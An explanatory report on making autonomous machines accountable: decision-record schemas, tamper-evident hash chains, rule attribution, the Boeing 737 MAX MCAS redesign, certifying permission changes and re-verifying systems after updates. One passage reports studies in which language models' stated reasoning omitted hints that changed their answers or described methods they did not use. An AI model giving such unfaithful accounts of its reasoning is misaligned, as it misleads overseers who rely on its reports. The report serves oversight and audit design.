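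The quarry can also measure its dispatchers' response times with unannounced drills. If the dispatchers answer 100 requests in a row within 20 seconds each, the quarry has good evidence that they miss fewer than 3 per cent under those conditions. Some drills should include simultaneous requests from all ten trucks. At 30 seconds a request, a dispatcher working alone would take five minutes to answer them all, and the last truck would need a safe place to wait until then.

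## Whether the record shows who decided, and why

Suppose a dispatcher answers requests from ten trucks in five minutes, and one of them drives onto a washed-out road. An investigator will want to know whether she released the truck, what it had reported to her, and which rule allowed it to proceed. The traceability formula requires an intact record that identifies the decision and the authority behind it. It does not specify what else the record must contain or ensure that a reader will understand the decision.

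### What a record has to contain

Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, compared more than 25 log formats and found none that covers a whole automated decision. Machine-learning software logs a network's output and a rule engine logs the rules it applied, but nothing requires a link between the two logs. He proposes a schema, a fixed list of fields in six groups, that puts everything about one decision into one record. He designed it for systems such as fraud checks, but it also fits some of the quarry truck's decisions.

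In this invented example, the truck comes to water on the north road and chooses to drive through it, and the dispatcher stops it:

| Group of fields | Entry for the stopped truck |
|---|---|
| Context | Whether to cross the water. Inputs: camera image; grant 12 (north road until 18:00); site map version 8 |
| Logic | Depth network 5.2: water 0.2 m deep, confidence 0.81. Rule 9, version 4: trucks may cross water up to 0.3 m deep. Final result: stop |
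| Other systems | Fleet program 3.1 supplied the route |
| Quality | Risk level high; site map two days old |
| Human override | Yes. Truck's choice: cross at 15 km/h. Dispatcher D2's choice: stop. Reason: road washed out. Delay: 4 seconds |
| Time and sealing | 14:20:09; entry 2 of the shift; full detail; linked to entry 1 |

If the log left out the truck's original choice, it would show only that the truck stopped at the water, and nobody would notice that rule 9 lets trucks onto a road that no longer exists.

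The schema requires a reason for every override of an automated decision. A dispatcher in a hurry cannot type one before she presses the button, so the truck should stop first and record a default such as "emergency stop". She can give her reason later in a second record that refers to the first, because the schema does not allow changes to a record after the software has sealed it.

Only ten fields are compulsory in every record: the schema's version, the decision's number and type, the kind of logic, the result, whether a person overrode it, the time, the place in the sequence, the link to the previous record, and the level of detail. The inputs, the rule and the rule's version appear only at the more detailed levels. If the dispatcher had not intervened, a minimal record would show that the truck chose to cross the water, but not under which rule or grant. The schema also has no separate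 field for a grant, so the example lists it among the inputs. For traceability, a quarry would have to make both the rule and the grant compulsory.

Solozobov excludes continuous control from the design. The truck adjusts its steering many times a second, and an investigator would learn little from a separate record of each adjustment. The schema suits distinct decisions, such as accepting a grant, stopping or resuming, and a plain series of measurements can cover the motion in between. Solozobov also estimates, without having measured it, that one program writing a simple chain of records could write about 3 to 13 fully detailed records a second. A planner that makes ten choices a second would come close to that limit, though faster methods exist.

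### What engineers can prove about a log

A proof that no action happens without a record works like the proofs about permission gates, and it also assumes that commands can reach the motors only through the gate. The gate has to write each record before it releases the command, so a power failure between the two steps leaves a record of an action that never happened. The truck therefore needs a second log entry for what it actually did.

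Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe a stricter record for software agents, called a governance receipt. It identifies the exact grant and rule versions behind a decision, and both the agent and the checking service sign it. An auditor can then apply the same rules to the recorded action and check whether they produce the same verdict. Kaul and colleagues assume that nobody has stolen the signing keys, that every check happens before the action, and that the receipts go into a log that nobody can alter without detection.

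The usual way to make alterations visible is a hash chain. It uses hashes like those in the excavator's leases, but each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H( *h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ )

A toy hash chain can be worked by hand. To get each entry's hash, we write its time as a number, add 31 times the previous hash, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. The first entry uses zero as the previous hash.

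| Entry | Event | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:05, truck accepts grant 12 | 31 × 0 + 1405 = 1,405 | 408 |
| 2 | 14:20, dispatcher orders a stop | 31 × 408 + 1420 = 14,068 | 110 |
| 3 | 14:31, dispatcher releases the truck | 31 × 110 + 1431 = 4,841 | 853 |

Suppose someone changes 14:20 to 14:15 to make the stop order look more prompt. The hash of entry 2 should now be 105, but the log still shows 110. If the forger corrects that too, the hash of entry 3 should be 698, but the log still shows 853. Swapping two entries also changes the hashes, so reordering can be detected too.

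A forger who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash, which leaves the log consistent. The chain therefore protects the log only if somebody else holds a copy of the latest hash, here 853. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two different inputs with the same hash, so a log that ends in 853 must contain the original entry 3 and the original hash before it. That earlier hash confirms entry 2 in the same way, and so on back to the first entry. The toy function is too weak for this, since a stop at 04:23 gets the same hash as one at 14:20. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

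Cutting entries off the end is easier than changing them. If somebody deletes entry 3, the first two still form a valid chain, and the truck appears to have driven off without the dispatcher's release. Sequence numbers reveal a gap in the middle of a log but not missing entries at the end. The truck could send its latest hash and entry number to an outside party every minute, which would leave at most the last minute exposed, but investigators most want the last minute before a crash. Solozobov notes a similar limit in a well-known 1999 design that changes its keys as it goes. An intruder cannot secretly rewrite entries from before the break-in, but can still delete entries or add false ones afterwards.

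A hash chain also cannot show that an entry was true when the truck recorded it. If the truck logged a water depth of 0.2 metres when the water was 0.6 metres deep, the chain would preserve the wrong depth, just as it would preserve a wrong time from a slow clock. To find such errors, an investigator needs a source independent of the truck, such as a quarry camera or the radio operator's log.

### Tracing a decision to a rule

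Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, prove when an investigator can attribute a decision to the rule that allowed it. They set two conditions. Every record must carry the identifier of the rule's version, and that identifier must lead to a lasting copy of the rule's text and to the authority responsible for it. Attribution then takes two lookups:

record → version → (text of the rule, responsible authority)

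If both conditions hold, both lookups succeed. If a record lacks the version, the first lookup fails for that decision. If the quarry has not kept the text or the name of the authority, the second fails. If either lookup fails, the investigator needs evidence from outside the log to attribute the decision.

Kumar and Jha acknowledge that the proof follows immediately from the definitions, but it identifies an easy mistake. If the safety manager finds out about the washed-out road, changes rule 9 and saves the new text over the old, the log still shows that the truck acted under version 4, but nobody can check what version 4 allowed or who approved it. Solozobov's minimal records fail at the first lookup because they need not name a rule.

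The quarry should keep old rules at least as long as the logs that refer to them. Solozobov gives six months as the minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. A record can also name the wrong version of the rules, for instance if an update fails and the truck keeps running version 3. Kaul and colleagues' receipts guard against one form of this by including a hash of the owner's rules as well as their version number. If the version number were attached to a different text, the hash would not match.

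### Why a complete record may not explain

Attribution shows that a rule allowed the truck to cross the water, but not why the truck crossed instead of waiting or turning round.

When an autonomous system runs an explicit agent program, like those that Fisher and Dennis verify, an engineer can learn from the log why it made a choice. The program crossed because it believed the water was 0.2 metres deep, and that belief triggered a plan to cross. The engineer can confirm that the recorded belief and plan produced the choice by changing the belief and running the program again. If the belief came from a neural network, however, the log doesn't explain why the network produced it. After the Cruise collision, investigators could attribute the pullover to the car's misclassification of the impact, but they then had to explain the misclassification.

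A learned planner has no such plans to record. The log can hold its inputs, version, output and a confidence score, and with the same inputs an engineer can often reproduce the choice, but that doesn't explain why the planner made it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) assesses how many of the schema's six groups different systems can fill in. A rule engine fills five automatically and needs extra software for the sixth, the sealing. Systems that mix rules with learned components fill some, and learned models alone fill very little. AI agents that delegate work to other agents fill none completely, because the decision and the evidence for it are scattered among them. Solozobov based these ratings on his own analysis of the designs, not on tests with real logs.

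Language models can also write out their reasons in plain words, but these reasons can be plausible and still omit something that changed the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by slipping hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

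A stated reason can also describe a process that never took place. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked for its method, the model described the school method of carrying the one. All three models are now old, so current rates may be quite different, but the results still show that nobody should accept a planner's stated reasons as the cause of its choice without a test.

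One such test is to rerun the decision with the stated reason removed. If a planner avoided the north road and the stated reason was water, an engineer can edit the water out of the input. If the planner still avoids the road, water was at most one of the causes. The test needs the original inputs, which is a reason to store them in full.

For learned components, Solozobov would ask what the system had authority to do rather than why it chose an action. That is enough to determine whether the system exceeded its authority. An investigator can establish that a truck left its permitted road without knowing why the network preferred another. But whoever has to prevent a recurrence also needs evidence of why it happened. Although some designers leave an agent's reasoning out of the record, it seems better to keep it as a clue, in a separate field so that nobody mistakes it for a rule or a grant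 of authority.

The reasons people give deserve some of the same caution. Dispatcher D2 may write "road washed out" an hour later, after hearing it from somebody else. The schema records how long a person took to intervene, and a very short time may suggest that she approved or rejected something without looking at it. Solozobov accepts that this is only a partial sign of whether she exercised real judgement.

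### What vehicle recorders store

The UN's 2026 rules for automated driving, whose main regulation is still a draft, include a recorder called the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). According to UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document*, the recorder keeps time-stamped events, such as somebody switching the system on or off, the vehicle leaving its operating domain, or the start of a fallback manoeuvre. Around a trigger such as a collision, it also stores a continuous series of motion measurements and sensor data. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* compares it to an aircraft's black box, because investigators can use the events to work out whether the system responded correctly.

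GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group on recorders agreed in April to require images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it, and that a May proposal would add the same window to the companion text.

This is a large change from the older UN rules on crash recorders for cars and vans. A recorder built to those rules could show how hard a car braked, but the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, excludes the vehicle's identity, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event.

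The new recorder is still mainly for investigating crashes. UNECE's example events show whether the system was driving and what it did, but not which rule it applied or on whose authority. The first version of the rules does not address remote assistance, so the recorder presumably need not log a remote agent's advice either. If a car drives into a closed construction zone without hitting anything, and nothing else triggers the recorder, an investigator may find a few time stamps and no images. Even when there is a crash, the decision that matters may have been made much more than seven seconds earlier. In the quarry example, the truck accepted its grant 15 minutes before it reached the water.

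For heavy vehicles, it is hard even to choose what should trigger data recording. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper from the trade bodies of vehicle makers and parts suppliers, argues that three of the existing triggers are unreliable signs of a crash: the vehicle's last stop, the activation of a safety system, and sudden deceleration. It describes sudden deceleration as too sensitive for data that the vehicle must keep for months. This trigger could also miss real collisions. If a 100-tonne truck travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary two-tonne car and pushes it along, the truck slows by only 0.2 metres per second, far less than in ordinary braking. The industry has an interest in storing less data, but this calculation supports its objection to the deceleration trigger.

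### Privacy and control over disclosure

The details that make a record useful to an investigator also reveal people's work and movements. European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. In many cases it also requires them to erase the data on request, but a hash chain is designed to make erasure visible.

Solozobov suggests storing personal inputs as hashes and people's names as pseudonyms. An investigator can then confirm that a camera image is the one the truck used, but only if a copy survives elsewhere. Nobody can recover the picture or rerun the decision from the hash alone. Pseudonyms also give little protection in a quarry with three dispatchers, since anyone with the shift roster can work out who D2 is. For inputs that investigators may need to read, Solozobov prefers encryption, with a trusted party holding the keys. Destroying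 a person's key makes their data unreadable and leaves the chain intact.

For road vehicles, UNECE limits access to the record. Under its *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the recorder's data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, so a maker cannot use a private format to withhold it. The vehicle's display must show when the system went on or off, but data protection rules may restrict who sees the exact times.

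A public format does not oblige anyone to hand over the data. After the Cruise collision, California complained that the company had not disclosed the dragging. No proof about a log can prevent an operator from withholding data, because the operator usually holds the log and decides what to show.

The quarry can deposit an outside copy of its latest hash and entry number every minute without revealing anything to the regulator about the dispatchers or their work. If the quarry later hands over entries 1 and 2 and the deposited number is 3, the regulator knows that an entry is missing. The law still has to give the regulator the power to demand that entry, and to penalise an operator who claims to have lost it.

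## Whether a guarantee survives a change to the system

A proof covers one version of a system. In one year, the quarry truck's maker may retrain the planner a dozen times and fit different brakes, while the quarry redraws its site map and changes who may issue grants. The old proof is still correct for the version it covered, but it may not apply to the truck as it now operates. Engineers then have to work out which guarantees still hold, preferably without proving everything again.

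### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing raised the limit on MCAS's authority during development but left the safety argument unchanged. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. It was not formally verified, but a proof that relied on the original limit would have gone out of date in the same way.

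As first designed, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. Partly because of that limit, Boeing's safety assessment concluded that a failure would be no worse than a "major" hazard, according to The SCSC Newsletter (2021), a publication for safety engineers. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft was certified, Boeing redesigned MCAS because test pilots had found the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. The redesigned system could act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far, according to the final report of the US House Transportation Committee.

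That limit applied to each activation, with no limit on the total. An earlier MCAS, on an Air Force tanker, could move the stabiliser only once per activation, but the one on the MAX could do so repeatedly. Two activations that nobody counteracted would move the stabiliser 5 degrees, more than eight times the figure in the safety assessment. AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development* reports that the released software could move the stabiliser to full nose-down. On Lion Air 610, the first flight that crashed, faulty data about the angle of the wings to the airflow made MCAS activate more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. A Boeing engineer had foreseen this in June 2016, writing that a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not think it was a safety issue.

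Boeing's programme leaders approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and an official who did not know about the redesign agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign. According to Courthouse News, FAA staff involved in flight tests knew, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the government's inspector general that they did not.

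Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about the wider operating range many times. The House committee accepts that some communications mentioned it. But Boeing's former chief engineer for the MAX told the committee that a change to MCAS would require updated certification plans, and an international review found that nobody had updated them. In AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned*, an FAA spokesman says the larger movement did not prompt a new safety assessment because it did not affect what the agency considered the most critical phase of flight, cruising at higher speeds.

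*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019) raises the question of whether poor communication explains why nobody dealt with the consequences as MCAS grew from "a relatively benign system" into "a much more aggressive system". A machine-checked proof that pilots could overcome a faulty MCAS might have helped. If it had assumed the original limit of 0.6 degrees per activation, it would have failed when rerun on the new design. Somebody would still have had to rerun it, and to notice that limiting each activation does not limit the total movement. The FAA (2022) later treated MCAS's repeated commands and the extent of its authority as separate safety issues.

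### Widening a permission

Boeing's change was dangerous because it gave the software more power. A change that looks like a simple extension of a machine's permissions can also remove power by accident. *Agenra*, the August 2026 paper on a permission gate that runs in the proof checker Lean, gives an example.

A software agent may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The gate holds two permissions in a fixed order and charges each request to the first one that covers it and has not been used up. Originally, the first permission allows one deletion of B and the second allows one deletion of A. Somebody then widens the first permission to cover either object:

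| What the agent tries | Original permissions | After the widening |
|---|---|---|
| Delete B, then A | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete A, then B | Allowed | B refused, because A used up the first permission |
| Delete A twice | Second deletion refused | Allowed, once under each permission |

The wider permission breaks a legitimate task and allows a forbidden one. A check that each object is still covered would pass, and so would a test run that happened to delete B first. In the quarry, A and B could be the south and north tips. A truck that took its first load south would be refused at the north tip but could go south again.

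A better rule for choosing which permission a request uses up would not solve the problem in general. Suppose one permission allows the agent to delete A or B, another allows it to delete A or C, and each can be used only once. When the agent deletes A, the gate has to count the deletion against one of them without knowing which request will come next. If it uses up the first, it must refuse a later request to delete B, and if it uses up the second, it must refuse a later request to delete C.

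### Certifying a revision

*Agenra* certifies that a revision keeps every permitted task by using a simulation, which here means a step-by-step matching of the old permissions to the new ones. The gate counts how often the agent has used each permission. The designers propose a list of pairs, each joining an old set of counts to a new one, and Lean checks two things:

1. The two starting counts form a pair on the list.
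2. From every pair on the list, any request that the old permissions allow is also allowed by the new ones, and the resulting counts again form a pair on the list.

If both hold, the new permissions can match the old ones for as long as the agent keeps making requests. So every permitted sequence survives, whatever its length:

permitted(old) ⊆ permitted(new).

The widened permission fails this check. The counts are given as (uses of the first permission, uses of the second). After the agent deletes A, the counts are (0, 1) under the old permissions and (1, 0) under the new ones. The agent can still delete B under the old permissions but not under the new ones, so no list of pairs can satisfy the check.

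A revision could instead keep the original permissions and add a third at the end, for one more deletion of A. Every request that was allowed before still uses the same permission, so each old count (*x*, *y*) can be paired with the new count (*x*, *y*, 0), and the revision passes. But the agent can now delete A twice, which the task forbids. The certificate is still correct, because it guarantees only that every request allowed before is still allowed.

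The researchers tested the method on 51 revisions that they wrote themselves. A separate program explored every permitted sequence and found that 21 revisions preserved every guarantee and 30 broke at least one. The method certified all 21 and none of the 30. The type of edit, such as a higher quota or an extra permission at the end, was enough to certify 16 of the 21, and the other five needed a simulation. The method also certified one change from a real product, an AI app builder that had raised its limit on free messages from five to ten. The researchers don't regard the 51 revisions as a representative sample of real changes, and the method can in principle refuse to certify a harmless revision.

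In a smaller set of eight revisions, four passed the check for preserved tasks but still allowed something forbidden, so safety needs a separate proof about the new permissions. Preserving tasks is also not always desirable. When the foreman closes a tip because people are working below it, the revision should break every task that ends there.

*Agenra* assumes that the gate handles one request at a time and that outside services respond in the same way under both sets of permissions. The second assumption is less likely to hold for a truck than for a file server, because a truck with new permissions can drive onto different ground.

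### Replacing a robot's skills

A permission is a short piece of text, so Lean can compare the old and new versions exactly. Nobody can do that with a retrained planner. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) instead put replacements through a series of tests and kept the old version ready in case the new one failed.

The experiment used a simulated robot arm with three replaceable skills: grasping, aligning and placing an object. Before a new version of a skill could be tested, checks had to show that the rest of the software could still call it, that the existing rules covered everything it might do, that it behaved much like the old version (for example, in how often it retried), and that the robot could still recover if it failed. A version that passed went into isolated tests and then into shadow mode, where it received the same inputs as the active version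 but did not control the arm. It could take over only after these stages, and a monitor could still restore the old version.

One example shows why checking each action is not enough. A new grasping skill succeeds more often, but it grips 40 per cent harder and skips an optional alignment check. Every grasp stays within the force limit, so a gate that checks actions one at a time allows them all. However, the recovery procedure relied on the alignment check, so the robot is now less able to recover from a failed grasp.

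In the main experiment, the robot went through six rounds of upgrades, repeated 15 times with different random conditions. The final round came out as follows:

| How the robot handled new versions | Tasks completed | Unsafe activations |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the original skills | 65.5% | 0% |
| Installed every new version at once | 72.9% | 60% |
| Checked and monitored each new version | 67.4% | 0% |

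The safety result is clear, but the claim that checking preserves most of the benefit of upgrades is doubtful. Installing every upgrade raised the completion rate by 7.4 percentage points over the original skills, while the checked upgrades raised it by only 1.9. Both estimates are imprecise because the results varied so much between runs.

In a separate test, the four checks stopped 18 of 24 faulty versions and accepted all 18 good ones. The other six faulty versions were borderline cases, left for the later stages to catch. Shadow mode was useful because the isolated tests completely missed one type of fault, a tendency to keep retrying under realistic timing.

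When the researchers disturbed the robot after an upgrade, for instance by adding noise to its sensors, restoring the old version worked about 80 per cent of the time. One failure in five is too many for a truck's last safeguard. Rollback also restores only the software, so if a faulty planner has already driven the truck onto soft ground, the old planner has to start from there. The researchers also designed the faults themselves, so the study is weak evidence about faults that nobody anticipated.

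### Proofs in modules

Engineers can reduce the work of re-verifying a system after a change by dividing the proof into modules. They give each component a contract, which states what the component may assume about the others and what it guarantees. They prove separately that each component meets its contract and that the contracts together imply the requirement for the whole machine. If a replacement component meets the old contract, the rest of the proof remains valid.

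The proof that the quarry truck stops within six seconds follows this pattern, with limits of 0.1 seconds for the software, 0.5 for the radio link and 5 for the brakes. The maker can fit any brakes that meet the five-second limit without changing the proof about the software.

Contracts also catch changes that are harmless separately but not together. Suppose one team adds features to the software, so that it reads commands only every 0.3 seconds and the truck stops within 5.8 seconds. Another team installs a radio link with a delay of up to 0.8 seconds and calculates that the truck stops within 5.9 seconds. Each team has compared its change with the original truck and found it acceptable, but with both changes the truck needs 6.1 seconds. Each change breaks a limit stated in the contracts, so somebody has to recalculate the stopping time with the current figures.

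The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international review of the 737 MAX, judged that the US rule for modified aircraft worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects.

Proofs take a lot of work even when a system is divided into modules. The seL4 kernel, which confines each program to its permissions, has about 9,300 lines of code, and verifying it took about 27 person-years, according to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. That figure covers only the original proof. After each change, the developers must repair every part of the proof that relied on the old code. A local fix may affect a few steps, but a new kind of permission can affect far more because every existing operation has to respect it.

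### Proofs written by AI

AI is greatly reducing the effort this repair work takes. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which general-purpose language models had to write programs for 12,504 specifications and prove the programs correct. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny (which automates much of the proving), 44 per cent in a version of Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. Models have improved a great deal since then, as the proofs from the OSS-Verify project show.

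ARIA changed its own plans because of this progress. It had intended to fund a team to build specialised AI for writing models and proofs, as part of its Safeguarded AI programme, led at first by David Dalrymple of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that the agency had dropped this part because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. Under the programme's new thesis, set out by Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the £18 million set aside for that work goes to open-source tools for modelling and proof instead.

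Some of these tools would directly help with maintenance. One plan is for a database that accepts a new fact only with a valid proof, without having to recheck everything already in it. If it works, the truck's maker could ask a team of agents to repair the proofs after every software update. The maker would have to trust the program that checks the proofs, but not the agents that write them.

When proofs can be redone quickly, it is easier to make the mistake of changing the specification to fit the new system. If Boeing had held a formal proof that MCAS never moves the stabiliser more than 0.6 degrees, the redesign would have invalidated it. With an agent that can produce a new proof within minutes, an engineer in a hurry could change the limit in the specification to 2.5 degrees and have every check pass, without anyone asking whether a pilot can still overcome a movement of that size.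 When a proof took months to repair, the delay at least gave people time to ask.

As proofs become easier, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and wants tools that help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions. ARIA's £20 million call for verified security software addresses the same concern. The funded teams spend six weeks building and formally verifying a component, and an independent team then spends a week trying to break it. ARIA includes this test because a specification may be incomplete and a model of the likely attackers may leave out real ones.

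The quarry could treat the right to change a specification as a form of authority. An agent could repair a proof without asking, but only a named engineer could change the six-second limit or the definition of a valid grant, and the log would keep both the old text and the reason for the change. Stating the purpose of a limit as a separate requirement also helps. The requirement "The pilots can always overcome MCAS" would have stayed the same through the redesign, and the new limit would have had to satisfy it.

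A valid proof can also be about a different version of the system. Ammann notes that anyone who relies on somebody else's proof needs good reason to believe that it is about their system. The truck could be designed not to start if the hash of its software differs from the one recorded with the proof. This check would detect a late software update but not a worn brake.

### Rules for planned changes

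Regulators cannot reassess a machine from scratch after every update, so they must decide which changes matter. Under the US rule for changed aircraft, a change is significant if, among other things, the assumptions used for certification no longer hold. This is similar to the test for whether a proof still applies. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026) proposed clearer definitions, under which the assessment would consider all earlier relevant changes to the aircraft. It also recommended a standard method for tracing which other parts a change affects, repeated until the list is complete.

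The FAA had aimed to update its changed product rule by the end of 2025 (Broderick, *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*). In mid-2026, the Department of Transportation's inspector general still listed its 2021 recommendation to update the rule as open.

A better rule for changed products might not have caught the MCAS redesign, because it took place while the FAA was still certifying the aircraft. To catch such changes, the agency needs to hear about them during development. Broderick reports that it was also working on a process to tell its engineers when a manufacturer changes a safety assessment. A 2020 law already requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems that move the flight controls without direct input from the pilot, according to AviTrader's *FAA implements stricter aircraft certification policy following Boeing 737 MAX crashes* (2023).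 When the FAA (2026) approved another version of the aircraft, the MAX-7, in August, it said it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls and safety assessments.

Other regulators let manufacturers obtain approval for some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts a "predetermined change control plan" for medical devices that contain AI. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each. Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, but a change that the provider specified in the original assessment does not count as one.

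This approach suits a machine with a verified guard. The truck's maker could list retraining the planner as a planned change, provided the guard stays the same and each new planner passes a fixed set of tests. A change to the guard, to the braking figure used in its proof, or to the rules on who may release a stopped truck would fall outside the plan and need a new review.
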